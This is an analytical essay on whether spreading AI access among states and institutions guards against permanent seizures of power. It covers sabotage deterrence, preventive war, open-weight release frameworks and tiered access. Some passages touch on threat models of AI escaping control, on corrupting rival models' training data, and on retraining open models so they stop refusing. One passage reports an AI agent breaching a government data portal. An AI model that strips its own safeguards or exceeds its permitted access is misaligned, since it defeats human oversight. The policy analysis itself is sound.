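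Wide access may also make the original disorder more likely, and this has to be weighed against any reduction in a strongman's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 10% chance of serious AI-related disorder in a decade, and that a would-be strongman who exploits it succeeds 30% of the time. The risk of a takeover is then 3%. If wide access doubled the chance of disorder, it would have to cut his chance of success below 15% to leave the country safer. Nobody knows the real figures. The effect on disorder is probably largest where institutions are already weak, which is also where exposing a leader achieves least.

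### From one country's strongman to permanent rule

Most strongmen come nowhere near permanent rule. Fujimori, for example, lasted eight years after his coup. To make his rule permanent, a leader would have to keep control at home without depending on people who might desert him. His regime would also have to survive his death and withstand or dominate other countries.

AI could help with the first two. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him closely. The AI would not age, and Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it, which would have solved both succession and disloyalty. Other countries are a separate problem, so MacAskill adds the condition that the country either becomes the world's hegemon or can keep a stable share of world power. El Salvador has about six million people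 and imports its chips, so even a perfectly loyal state there would last only as long as stronger countries tolerated it. If borders froze, however, such a regime might no longer need their tolerance.

The danger is therefore concentrated in the few countries that lead in AI, above all the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. V-Dem's 2026 report finds that democracy for the average citizen of Western Europe and North America is at its lowest level in more than 50 years, mainly because of what it calls ongoing autocratization in the United States. This finding relies on the judgment of country experts, and a democracy's score can fall while the country remains far from a dictatorship.

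Seizing power could also shrink a leading country's lead in AI. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 140,000 people, including many academics. A ruler who purged his country's AI laboratories might fall behind foreign rivals, unless his AI could already do the researchers' work.

That exception makes timing important. A ruler who would normally last eight or ten years could be in office when AI becomes able to replace soldiers, officials and scientists, and he would need to keep power only until then. Disorder that put him in office shortly before that point could have permanent effects, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Once AI can replace these people, the main obstacle to him might be other states with strong AI of their own.

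## Whether spread among states keeps a balance or provokes a first strike

States are the holders of AI most likely to pass the four tests for an effective rival, although those that buy their chips or models abroad will find it hard to be independent. If even a tenth of the world's roughly 190 states passed, nobody could easily subdue them all. But states sometimes go to war because they expect an opponent to grow stronger. The spread of AI among them could keep a balance of power or give the leading state a reason to attack before its rivals catch up.

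### The argument about nuclear weapons

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz asked the same question about nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), subtitled "More May Be Better". He noted that the bomb had reached only seven states in 35 years, even counting India and Israel, and expected it to keep spreading slowly. An attacker who fails to destroy every warhead could lose several cities, so a small state with a few well-hidden warheads can deter a large one. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), Waltz called nuclear weapons a force for peace that gives their owners security at reasonable cost.

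Scott Sagan of Stanford University argues against Waltz in their book-length debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He expects new nuclear states to lack the organisational controls needed to keep their weapons safe. Officers may hide mistakes that would embarrass them, and generals may prefer a war now to a harder one later.

*Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once. If each of nine nuclear states had a 0.1% chance per year of firing a weapon by mistake, the chance of at least one launch in fifty years would be about 36%. With twenty states, it would be about 63%.

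History doesn't settle the argument. No nuclear war has happened since the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949, but if the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one until now would still have been 46%. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. Waltz's side can say that the war stayed small, and Sagan's side can say that the weapons did not prevent it.

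### Where AI differs from the bomb

Waltz's optimism depended on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, but AI models spread quickly. Every new nuclear state has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a state can copy a model's weights in hours. Building a frontier model still takes a huge number of chips, which are almost as hard to get as bomb material. So the comparison with nuclear weapons holds better for building AI models than for using them.

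Deterrence also requires an opponent to know what it faces. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test, but AI is much harder to count than missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out. Tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. One side could also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

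A warhead from 1990 can still destroy a city, but an AI model from last year may be far behind. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and tempt rivals to strike the leader's AI infrastructure. The nuclear powers had decades to work out their red lines, but nobody knows where states would draw them over AI.

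The biggest difference may be that AI offers no obvious second strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a nuclear standoff in which one state considers attacking first. Let π be its chance of destroying the other's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of trying. It gains from attacking only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

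If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must be worth at least 1,020 when the attack has a 50% chance of success, and at least 9,100 when it has a 10% chance. Well-hidden warheads and severe retaliation both raise this threshold.

In the paper's model of a race to AGI, moving first means building AGI first. The winner then dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot retaliate. If AI might escape human control, a state that holds back still faces that danger because its opponent will carry on. So the fear of disaster, which restrains nuclear powers, gives neither side a reason to wait.

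This conclusion assumes that AGI brings total domination. A state that lost the race might still have its nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures that protect them. Waiting would also make the world safer if it persuaded the other side to slow down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

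Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that states can deter each other without a second strike, by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI before it is finished. They argue that no major power would accept another's attempt to build superintelligence, since it would be in danger whether the project succeeded or escaped control, and that a state expecting sabotage has little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the superpowers.

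The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first read the developers' messages. Hackers or insiders might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly and nobody could be sure why. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because above-ground data centres can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

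They want states to keep this standoff stable by agreeing on what each step means and building large data centres far from cities. They also want states to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary services such as a shopping assistant. AI inspectors might one day report whether a site is training a forbidden model without revealing anything else. They argue that states should not fortify their data centres, just as the Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want states to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, because deterrence works only on rational opponents.

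If they are right, a rival only needs to be able to wreck the leader's project, not to have AI as good as the leader's. A few powers with missiles and skilled hackers could therefore prevent permanent rule even if AI didn't spread widely. Wider access to hacking tools would let more states do this, but each additional state could also attack by mistake. If each rival had a 5% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, a leader with ten rivals would face about a 40% chance per year of a needless attack. Developers who learned to train models on scattered machines would also leave saboteurs with fewer targets.

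Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is believable. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to go to war over what looks like harmless software research. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks alone might not stop a project. But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. In that case, the threat would become believable only when carrying it out was most dangerous.

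The historical record on attacking nuclear programmes is not encouraging either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its nuclear programme in secret. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not. States have mostly attacked the programmes of opponents who did not yet have the bomb, and the leading AI powers already have it.

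Even successful sabotage would probably only delay AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that it is implausible that deterrence could halt progress permanently. If developers became very good at resisting hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more optimistic, suggesting that the threat of sabotage alone might lead states to police themselves, but it also says that sabotage could escalate.

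Other critics would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's 2026 report for the American research organisation RAND, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommends preparing to withstand whatever AI brings instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

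### When it pays to attack now

Suppose a leading state has a 70% chance of defeating its main rival if it attacks now, but only a 40% chance if it attacks next year, because the rival's AI is catching up. Victory is worth 100, and the war does 50 worth of damage to the leader whether or not it wins. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 50, or 20. Attacking next year is worth −10, so the leader chooses between war now and peace. It attacks if peace is worth 10 to it and keeps the peace if peace is worth 30.

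The rival would offer the leader better terms to avoid the attack. But the leader knows that the rival will be stronger next year and could then break its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which builds on Robert Powell's work, shows that in such cases the declining power attacks unless its losses from war would be large enough. In this example, with peace worth 10, those losses would have to be at least 60.

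Diffusion could raise or lower each number. The table varies them one at a time, and peace stays at 10 in every row but the last.

| Number | How diffusion could prevent the attack | How diffusion could provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning now (70%) | Rivals already have good AI defences: at 55%, attacking is worth 5 | Rivals use a model whose flaws the leader knows: at 80%, attacking is worth 30 |
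| Chance of winning next year (40%) | Rivals have stopped gaining: at 70%, the leader loses nothing by waiting | Rivals are gaining faster: at 20%, the leader expects worse terms in peace |
| Prize (100) | Others would soon copy whatever gave the leader its power: at 80, attacking is worth 6 | Victory would also keep dangerous AI from many states: at 120, attacking is worth 34 |
| Cost of war (50) | Rivals can answer with AI-assisted cyberattacks: at 65, attacking is worth 5 | Cheap drones spare the leader's soldiers: at 40, attacking is worth 30 |
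| Peace (10) | Trade in AI makes everyone richer: at 30, the leader waits | The leader fears accidents and terrorism: at 0, the leader attacks |

The risk of a first strike therefore depends heavily on timing. AI that rivals already have makes an attack less likely to succeed, while AI that the leader expects them to get next year gives it a reason to attack before then. If the leader's chance of winning fell by only two percentage points a year, it would lose little by waiting, which is one reason Waltz welcomed slow spread. But slow spread also gives the leader more years of dominance, in which it might entrench itself without a war.

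Followers can also have a reason to attack. Suppose a follower would win only 30% of the time, so that attacking is worth −20 to it. If it expects the leader to rule permanently, which it values at −60, it attacks even though it will probably lose. If diffusion lets it expect to catch up, making peace worth 0, it waits, though the same prospect alarms the leader.

These sums assume that both sides know the odds, which is unlikely when AI is so hard to count. Suppose a war would do only 10 worth of damage to each side, the leader believes it has a 70% chance of winning, and the follower believes its own chance is 60%. The leader won't accept less than 60 of the 100 at stake, and the follower won't accept less than 50, so no division satisfies them both.

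The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* sets out the factors that push states towards preventive war. It concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 430* (2025) that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so advisers who explain its importance to governments may add to the danger.

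A leading state could reduce the danger of a first strike by making its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this is very hard when adversaries are sure that the United States will gain such an advantage and wants to use it, but they are more likely to be unsure, and then even partial reassurance might keep them from attacking.

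### Talks between the United States and China

In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House expected the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry described the talks as covering both risks and benefits, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying this work had begun. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release.

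A channel like this would be especially useful if states were threatening to sabotage each other's AI, because an agent's accidental break-in to a foreign computer could look like a deliberate attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the US and China would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about.

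The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

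That week Trump also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This would spread the technology with a fixed delay. In the example, the leader's chance of winning would stop falling, so it would have less reason to attack. But China would have to accept second place, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

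The two leading powers might cooperate more closely against everyone else. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that shared dangers, such as the spread of AI to others, could lead rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation. One precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Moscow and Washington both supported and which recognises only five nuclear states. A similar agreement on AI could prevent a war between the two leaders and make it much harder for any other country to rival them.

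### Why AI may favour strong states

A few warheads can protect a small country from a much larger one, but AI tends to multiply the strength a country already has. If a poor state and a rich one download the same model, the rich one will gain more because it can run more copies.

The spread of AI may not harm all states equally. States with few security engineers will probably take longest to fix the flaws in their power grids and water systems. Suppose a strong state is five times as powerful as a weak one, and that AI-assisted crime, hacking and rebellion reduce the strong one's power by 10% and the weak one's by 40%. Both would be weaker, but the strong state would be more dominant, with 7.5 times the weak one's power.

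These figures are only illustrative, and the effect could be the opposite. Hackers have more networks to attack in a rich country, and can do less damage in one whose hospitals still keep paper records. Weak states are probably in most danger where AI helps armed groups or criminals more than it helps the police.

### Relying on one supplier, or building their own

A small state that can't protect itself may attach itself to a stronger one. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that Washington could cut other countries off, and the Stimson Center expects some of them to turn to Chinese AI, which would make them dependent on Beijing instead.

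If the 20 rivals in the earlier example formed two blocs, each of which succeeded or failed as one, the chance that at least one stopped a consolidator would fall from 88% to 19%. But a bloc can be much stronger than its members, and if each bloc had a 65% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would return to 88%. Clients of the consolidator would add very little to the chance of stopping it.

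During the Cold War, Japan and West Germany relied on American nuclear protection and did not build the bomb. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, so France built its own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar argument about AI at Davos in January 2026, saying Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between hegemons and giant cloud companies.

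Other middle powers are trying to build their own models. South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build a national model and dropped two of them in January 2026. One of the two was the internet company Naver, whose entry contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. In February, the Indian company Sarvam presented two models trained with the help of government-subsidised chips. The larger has 105 billion parameters, about a twenty-seventh as many as Kimi K3.

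A country that trains its own model knows what went into it and can make the next version without permission. But most national AI projects are small and use American-designed chips. The European Union announced plans in 2025 for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Unless newer chips made up the difference, all five together would have less than a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

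Middle powers could pool their money and chips in a joint laboratory, which would have a better chance of staying near the frontier. They would need to keep copies of the weights in every member state and agree in advance on who could use the models in a crisis. Otherwise, the laboratory would become another supplier whose service one government could cut off.

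## Which forms of access keep rivals alive at the least risk

Like any developer, a joint laboratory run by several middle powers would have to decide who could use its model and on what terms. It could publish the weights on the day of release, let a few approved organisations query the model on its own servers, or choose something in between. The table compares seven forms of access on the four tests for an effective rival and on the danger each one adds. These are rough judgements, and several are disputed.

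| Form of access | Capacity | Independence | Durability | Will | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on release day | Near the frontier, for anyone with the chips | High, apart from flaws the maker left in | The file lasts but ages | Reaches friends and enemies alike | Highest, and irreversible |
| Open weights after tests or a delay | Lower by the length of the delay | Same as above | Better, if a schedule binds the maker | Same as above | Lower, for dangers that tests can find |
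| Tiered release | High for approved users | High for those who can download, low for others | Depends on continued approval | Approvers may exclude opponents | Lower, but weights can leak |
| Vetted access for defenders | The frontier itself | Low, since the host can end it | As long as the host agrees | Mostly firms on good terms with the host | Low |
| Public or shared compute | Adds the chips that open weights lack | From companies, but not from the government that pays | A few years per generation of chips | Depends on who gets time on the machines | Low by itself |
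| Several frontier projects | Highest | From each other, less so from their governments | As long as the money lasts | Each may want to win | Pressure to race |
| Equal access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties | Enough to expose and refuse, but not to fight | Depends on who runs the servers | As long as the institutions last | Strongest in opposition parties | Lowest |

Access rarely changes what people want, so the column on will mostly records whom each form reaches.

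### Publishing at once or after a test

The simplest proposal is a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Jake Gold, an engineer in San Francisco, asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to support such a law in his *An open letter to Dario* (2026). Gold expects it to slow AI development. One possible reason is that free models may reduce developers' revenue and discourage expensive research, as a survey of the debate by Georgetown University's CSET notes.

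Gold's law would not cover models that companies use only internally. A company that had to give away every model it sold would have a reason to keep its best model for internal use. Exclusive access to a much stronger model is one of the three coup routes. The law could therefore improve the models available to the public while widening the gap between those models and the best ones.

Immediate release also leaves no time to look for dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks.

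Testing a model before publishing its weights is a compromise. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company did this with its model Inkling. Its staff ran tests, and four outside organisations looked for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Because anyone can train a published model to stop refusing requests, the company also tested versions it had made to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more useful for attacks than existing open models, so the company published the weights.

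The weakness of this standard is that each new release raises the baseline for judging the next one. If every developer accepted up to 10% more danger than existing models posed, ten successive releases could multiply the danger by 2.6. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up even when each release looks acceptable.

People also disagree over whether tests should be mandatory, as Anthropic wants. TBPN warns in *The Three Anthropic Proposals* that small companies with safe models could spend years in a queue. David Sacks and other critics say such scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the voluntary review that the White House set up in 2026 apparently excludes open models.

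Testing can also be too weak or give officials too much power. Under one proposal for mandatory federal testing, analysed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), testers could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Such testing is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, argues that voluntary testing had in practice become licensing by June 2026, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to pass. Officials who could refuse a release without stating a standard could block a rival as easily as a dangerous model.

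### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

Companies can stop publishing weights at any time. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Inkling's open release does not commit Thinking Machines to opening its later models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a way to make open releases more dependable.

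American laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, so the laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule protecting them from lawsuits over this cooperation. In a Manhattan Institute proposal, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer would require any laboratory that used the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators had judged each one safe enough.

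They want businesses to be able to plan around American open models. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models accounted for more than 45% of weekly use on the model marketplace OpenRouter. The three authors attribute this mainly to price, since any company with servers can host an open model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. They accept that their proposal could work only within a narrow range, where the models are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the companies' most valuable secrets.

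How much this would strengthen rivals depends on the delay. Suppose each laboratory published a model every year that matched the frontier of a year earlier, and the frontier doubled in capability every six months. The frontier would then be 4 times as capable as the American open model at its release and 16 times as capable just before the next one. Chinese open models are currently closer to the frontier than this, so the American ones would add little capacity. But if China stopped publishing weights, after three years the frontier would be about 114 times as capable as the last Chinese model. American releases would then make a large difference, so the trade is best understood as insurance against China stopping.

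A second source of models would also make users more independent. The Manhattan Institute reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Neither finding shows that anyone planted the behaviour, but a ministry that also had a good American model could compare its code with the Chinese model's. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

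Congress could offer laboratories an antitrust safe harbour in return for publishing weights, but this would work only if they needed the protection. Several current and former antitrust officials doubt that they do, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". However, Just Security reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. If officials clarified the law through unconditional guidance, laboratories would have little reason to publish weights in return for a safe harbour.

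The proposal would also help laboratories stop distillation, one way that followers catch up without permission. Rivals would give up some of that unofficial access in return for models that the laboratories chose and published later. Whether this would be a good trade depends on how long the delay was and whether Congress could enforce the schedule.

### Opening models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open each model only as far as they can show to be safe. Most models could have fully open weights. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, only approved researchers could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already do something similar, giving sensitive data only to approved users who agree to protect it. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system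 that doesn't give them its weights. Some models might be too dangerous to open at all.

AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with experts on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, and would coordinate them internationally, because one company's caution may achieve little without common standards. In 2025 Anthropic kept the weights of Opus 4 private and warned that the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic tested for, so the scores do not show that R1 was as dangerous, but nobody had to check before its release.

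Users of a sandbox or any other hosted account depend on the developer, while those who download the weights do not. But every download adds a chance of theft. If 1,000 organisations held the weights and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%, and one leak could make the model available to everyone.

The top tier is the hardest problem. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits could leave most of the world without access to the strongest models, and say that this might still be the safest course. But governments and companies that kept such a model for themselves would be in the best position to consolidate power, and the access tiers would stop others from matching them. The danger would be smaller if several governments that distrusted each other had the model, or if none could use it without the others'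 consent.

### Six stages for a developer to follow

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 is a procedure for developers who plan to release open weights. It has six stages:

1. Identify the risks. The framework covers misuse and accidents. It leaves out AI escaping human control, because its authors found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse.
2. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk, using the framework's four criteria, which include society's resilience. In judging who might misuse a model, developers should remember that an ordinary user does not need the skill to remove its safeguards if a professional team has already published a version without them.
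3. Analyse the model as an attacker would, by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible. Compare it with what people can already get, and test most intensively if it is stronger than the best closed models.
4. Put it in a zone. Developers can publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and hold back a red one.
5. Reduce the risk. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to be one of the most durable methods. In some experiments, retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples undid attempts to make it forget what it had already learned.
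6. Govern what happens afterwards, with duties for the companies that host and modify the model as well as for its maker.

Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, staged the release of GLM-5.3 in this way. Approved security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened hosted access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders a short head start, and anyone could still get a copy that nobody could withdraw.

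Under the framework, developers should weigh the benefits of openness, including the spread of power, against the risks. But its four threshold criteria all concern the harm a release might do, and it offers no way to measure the harm of letting only a few actors control a model. A cautious developer could follow every stage and still give too little weight to the danger of a permanent lock-in of power. The stages also depend on the developer's honesty unless outsiders can check the results.

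### Defenders, courts and public computers

Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, adds the least risk relative to the capability it provides. Thinking Machines suggests going further by letting approved defenders fine-tune a strong model on the provider's servers. Defenders could then adapt the model to their own systems, and the provider could still monitor their work and end their access.

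Glasswing, whose members use a restricted model to find and fix software flaws, protects many people outside the programme, because a repaired program is safer for everyone who uses it. But it creates almost no independent rivals. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes an argument that Glasswing might break US competition law by giving its members exclusive access to a model far more capable than any public one. Whatever a court would decide, a government outside such a programme has to rely on its members to fix the flaws they find. It might be better off running a slightly older model on its own machines.

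Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could use AI to check government records, find contradictions in official accounts and draft laws quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing capabilities among several independent groups, which could include all of these institutions. They don't need a model that can design a virus for this work, so a developer could remove the most dangerous biology from its model without making it much less useful as a check on the government.

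The independence of a legislature or opposition party would depend on how its access to AI was arranged. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for one dollar, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, an executive-branch agency. A legislature that relied on such an agreement would be using a service arranged by the people it was supposed to oversee. It would be safer with its own budget and staff, and with downloaded weights on machines in its own building. An opposition party would need similar protection, and public money for it would have to follow a fixed rule so that ministers could not withhold it.

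Publicly owned compute could give universities and small companies the chips they lack. CSET notes that many of them cannot use open models at scale without more compute. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 chips closely related to Nvidia's H100. In about a month, all these chips running at 40% of their top speed could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates it took to train Kimi K2.5. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 300 times as much compute as Isambard-AI has.

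A public computer also moves control from a company to a government, which can refuse computing time to researchers it dislikes. Its users still depend on the chipmaker. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

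Vitalik Buterin proposes choosing which technologies to speed up instead of deciding who gets each model. He set out the idea in a late 2023 essay and describes it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He favours technologies that help people defend themselves rather than do harm, and that spread power rather than let a small elite decide for everyone. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts.

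Defensive technologies avoid part of the usual trade-off between keeping rivals alive and limiting risk. Clean air protects a city from a virus, whether a terrorist or a government releases it, and it requires no surveillance. Good encryption protects a dissident without giving her a weapon.

The main objection is that many technologies help attackers and defenders equally, as Thinking Machines points out about AI that finds flaws in software. Even a purely defensive technology can help an aggressor, since a state with a good missile shield could attack with less fear of retaliation. A lasting advantage for defence would also protect tyrants.

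How well attack and defence can be separated depends on the field. Masks and air filters are almost purely defensive. Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biology may be partly separable, because much of it comes from specific documents about methods and materials that a developer can leave out of the training data. A capable model might still work out some of what is missing, and a user could supply the missing documents. In software, attackers and defenders usually both start by finding a flaw, so developers can do little more than give defenders a head start.

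Buterin also suggests a global "soft pause" for emergencies, built into industrial AI hardware, according to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive. Chips would stop unless several international bodies signed a permission every week, and a pause could cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The same permission would apply to every chip, so nobody could switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. This would make the system much less useful to someone trying to consolidate power than chips that need individual licences. The danger is that anyone who kept a secret supply of chips without the mechanism could have most of the world's working compute during a pause.

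### One frontier project or several

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Some people who worry about safety also favour a single project, because a developer with no close rival can stop when something goes wrong without being overtaken. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, argues that cooperation between laboratories could avoid a race to the bottom. It cites OpenAI's charter, which promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead.

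The commission wanted America to win a race with other countries, so a single national project would not necessarily reduce the number of competitors worldwide. It would also remove the other laboratories, whose staff could notice a secret plan or build AI able to resist it.

Suppose the leaders of any project have a 5% chance of trying to seize power. If there is only one project, nobody can stop them. With five projects, the chance that at least one tries rises to 23%, but the other four may be able to stop it. If they stop 90% of attempts, the risk of a successful takeover falls to about 2.5%. If they stop only 70%, it rises to about 7%, so five projects are worse than one. The two arrangements are about equally risky when the others stop 80% of attempts.

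Racing would also increase the risk of an accident. In the favourable case, having five projects instead of one reduces the risk of a takeover by 2.5 percentage points, so five are better only if racing adds less than that to the risk of catastrophe. People who think alignment is hard will usually expect racing to add more, while those who think it is easy will worry more about who controls the single project.

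Counting companies may overstate the number of independent checks on power. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, but one government could give orders to all of them. The laboratories also share investors and suppliers. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and both Amazon and Alphabet have large stakes in Anthropic. Two projects under rival governments might therefore provide a better check than five in one country, though they would probably also race harder.

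Laboratories could instead stay separate and agree to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having the companies coordinate their pace, and finally having countries cooperate. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US courts might treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports concern in Washington that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

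Whether laboratories remain rivals after making an agreement depends mostly on what they agree to. They can share warnings about dangerous behaviour and still compete. If they also agree on which customers to serve and when to release each model, they begin to act as one bloc, and the public faces the risks of a single project without a single body to hold responsible. Independent evaluators reduce this danger only if they answer to someone other than the laboratories and can publish what they find.

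### Counting effective rivals

To see whether a form of access is working, one could count the organisations that are able to do the following without anyone's permission:

- Run a capable model for a year with every outside AI supplier cut off. They would need the weights, enough chips and power, and staff who could repair the system.
- Train a successor that stayed within a year of the frontier. Z.ai and DeepSeek may be closer to passing this test than Moonshot, which relies more on foreign data centres.
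- Defend their own networks. A tester could attack copies of the networks with the strongest available model every few months and record how often the defenders kept control.

Organisations that would all stop on the same order should count as one. Blockchain researchers use a similar measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of parties that could take over a network by colluding. For AI, it could be the smallest number of governments that could together stop everyone on the list. That number is probably in the dozens for running a downloaded model on existing machines, about two for training at the frontier (the United States and China), and possibly one for buying the most advanced new chips.

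Will is harder to measure, but there are records of how often courts and legislatures have overruled a government that then complied, how often companies have refused unlawful requests, and whether any of those companies lost access to AI afterwards. Two other measures would show whether the supply of models was weakening: how far open models lag on private tests, and how many countries had developers who published a strong open model in the past six months.

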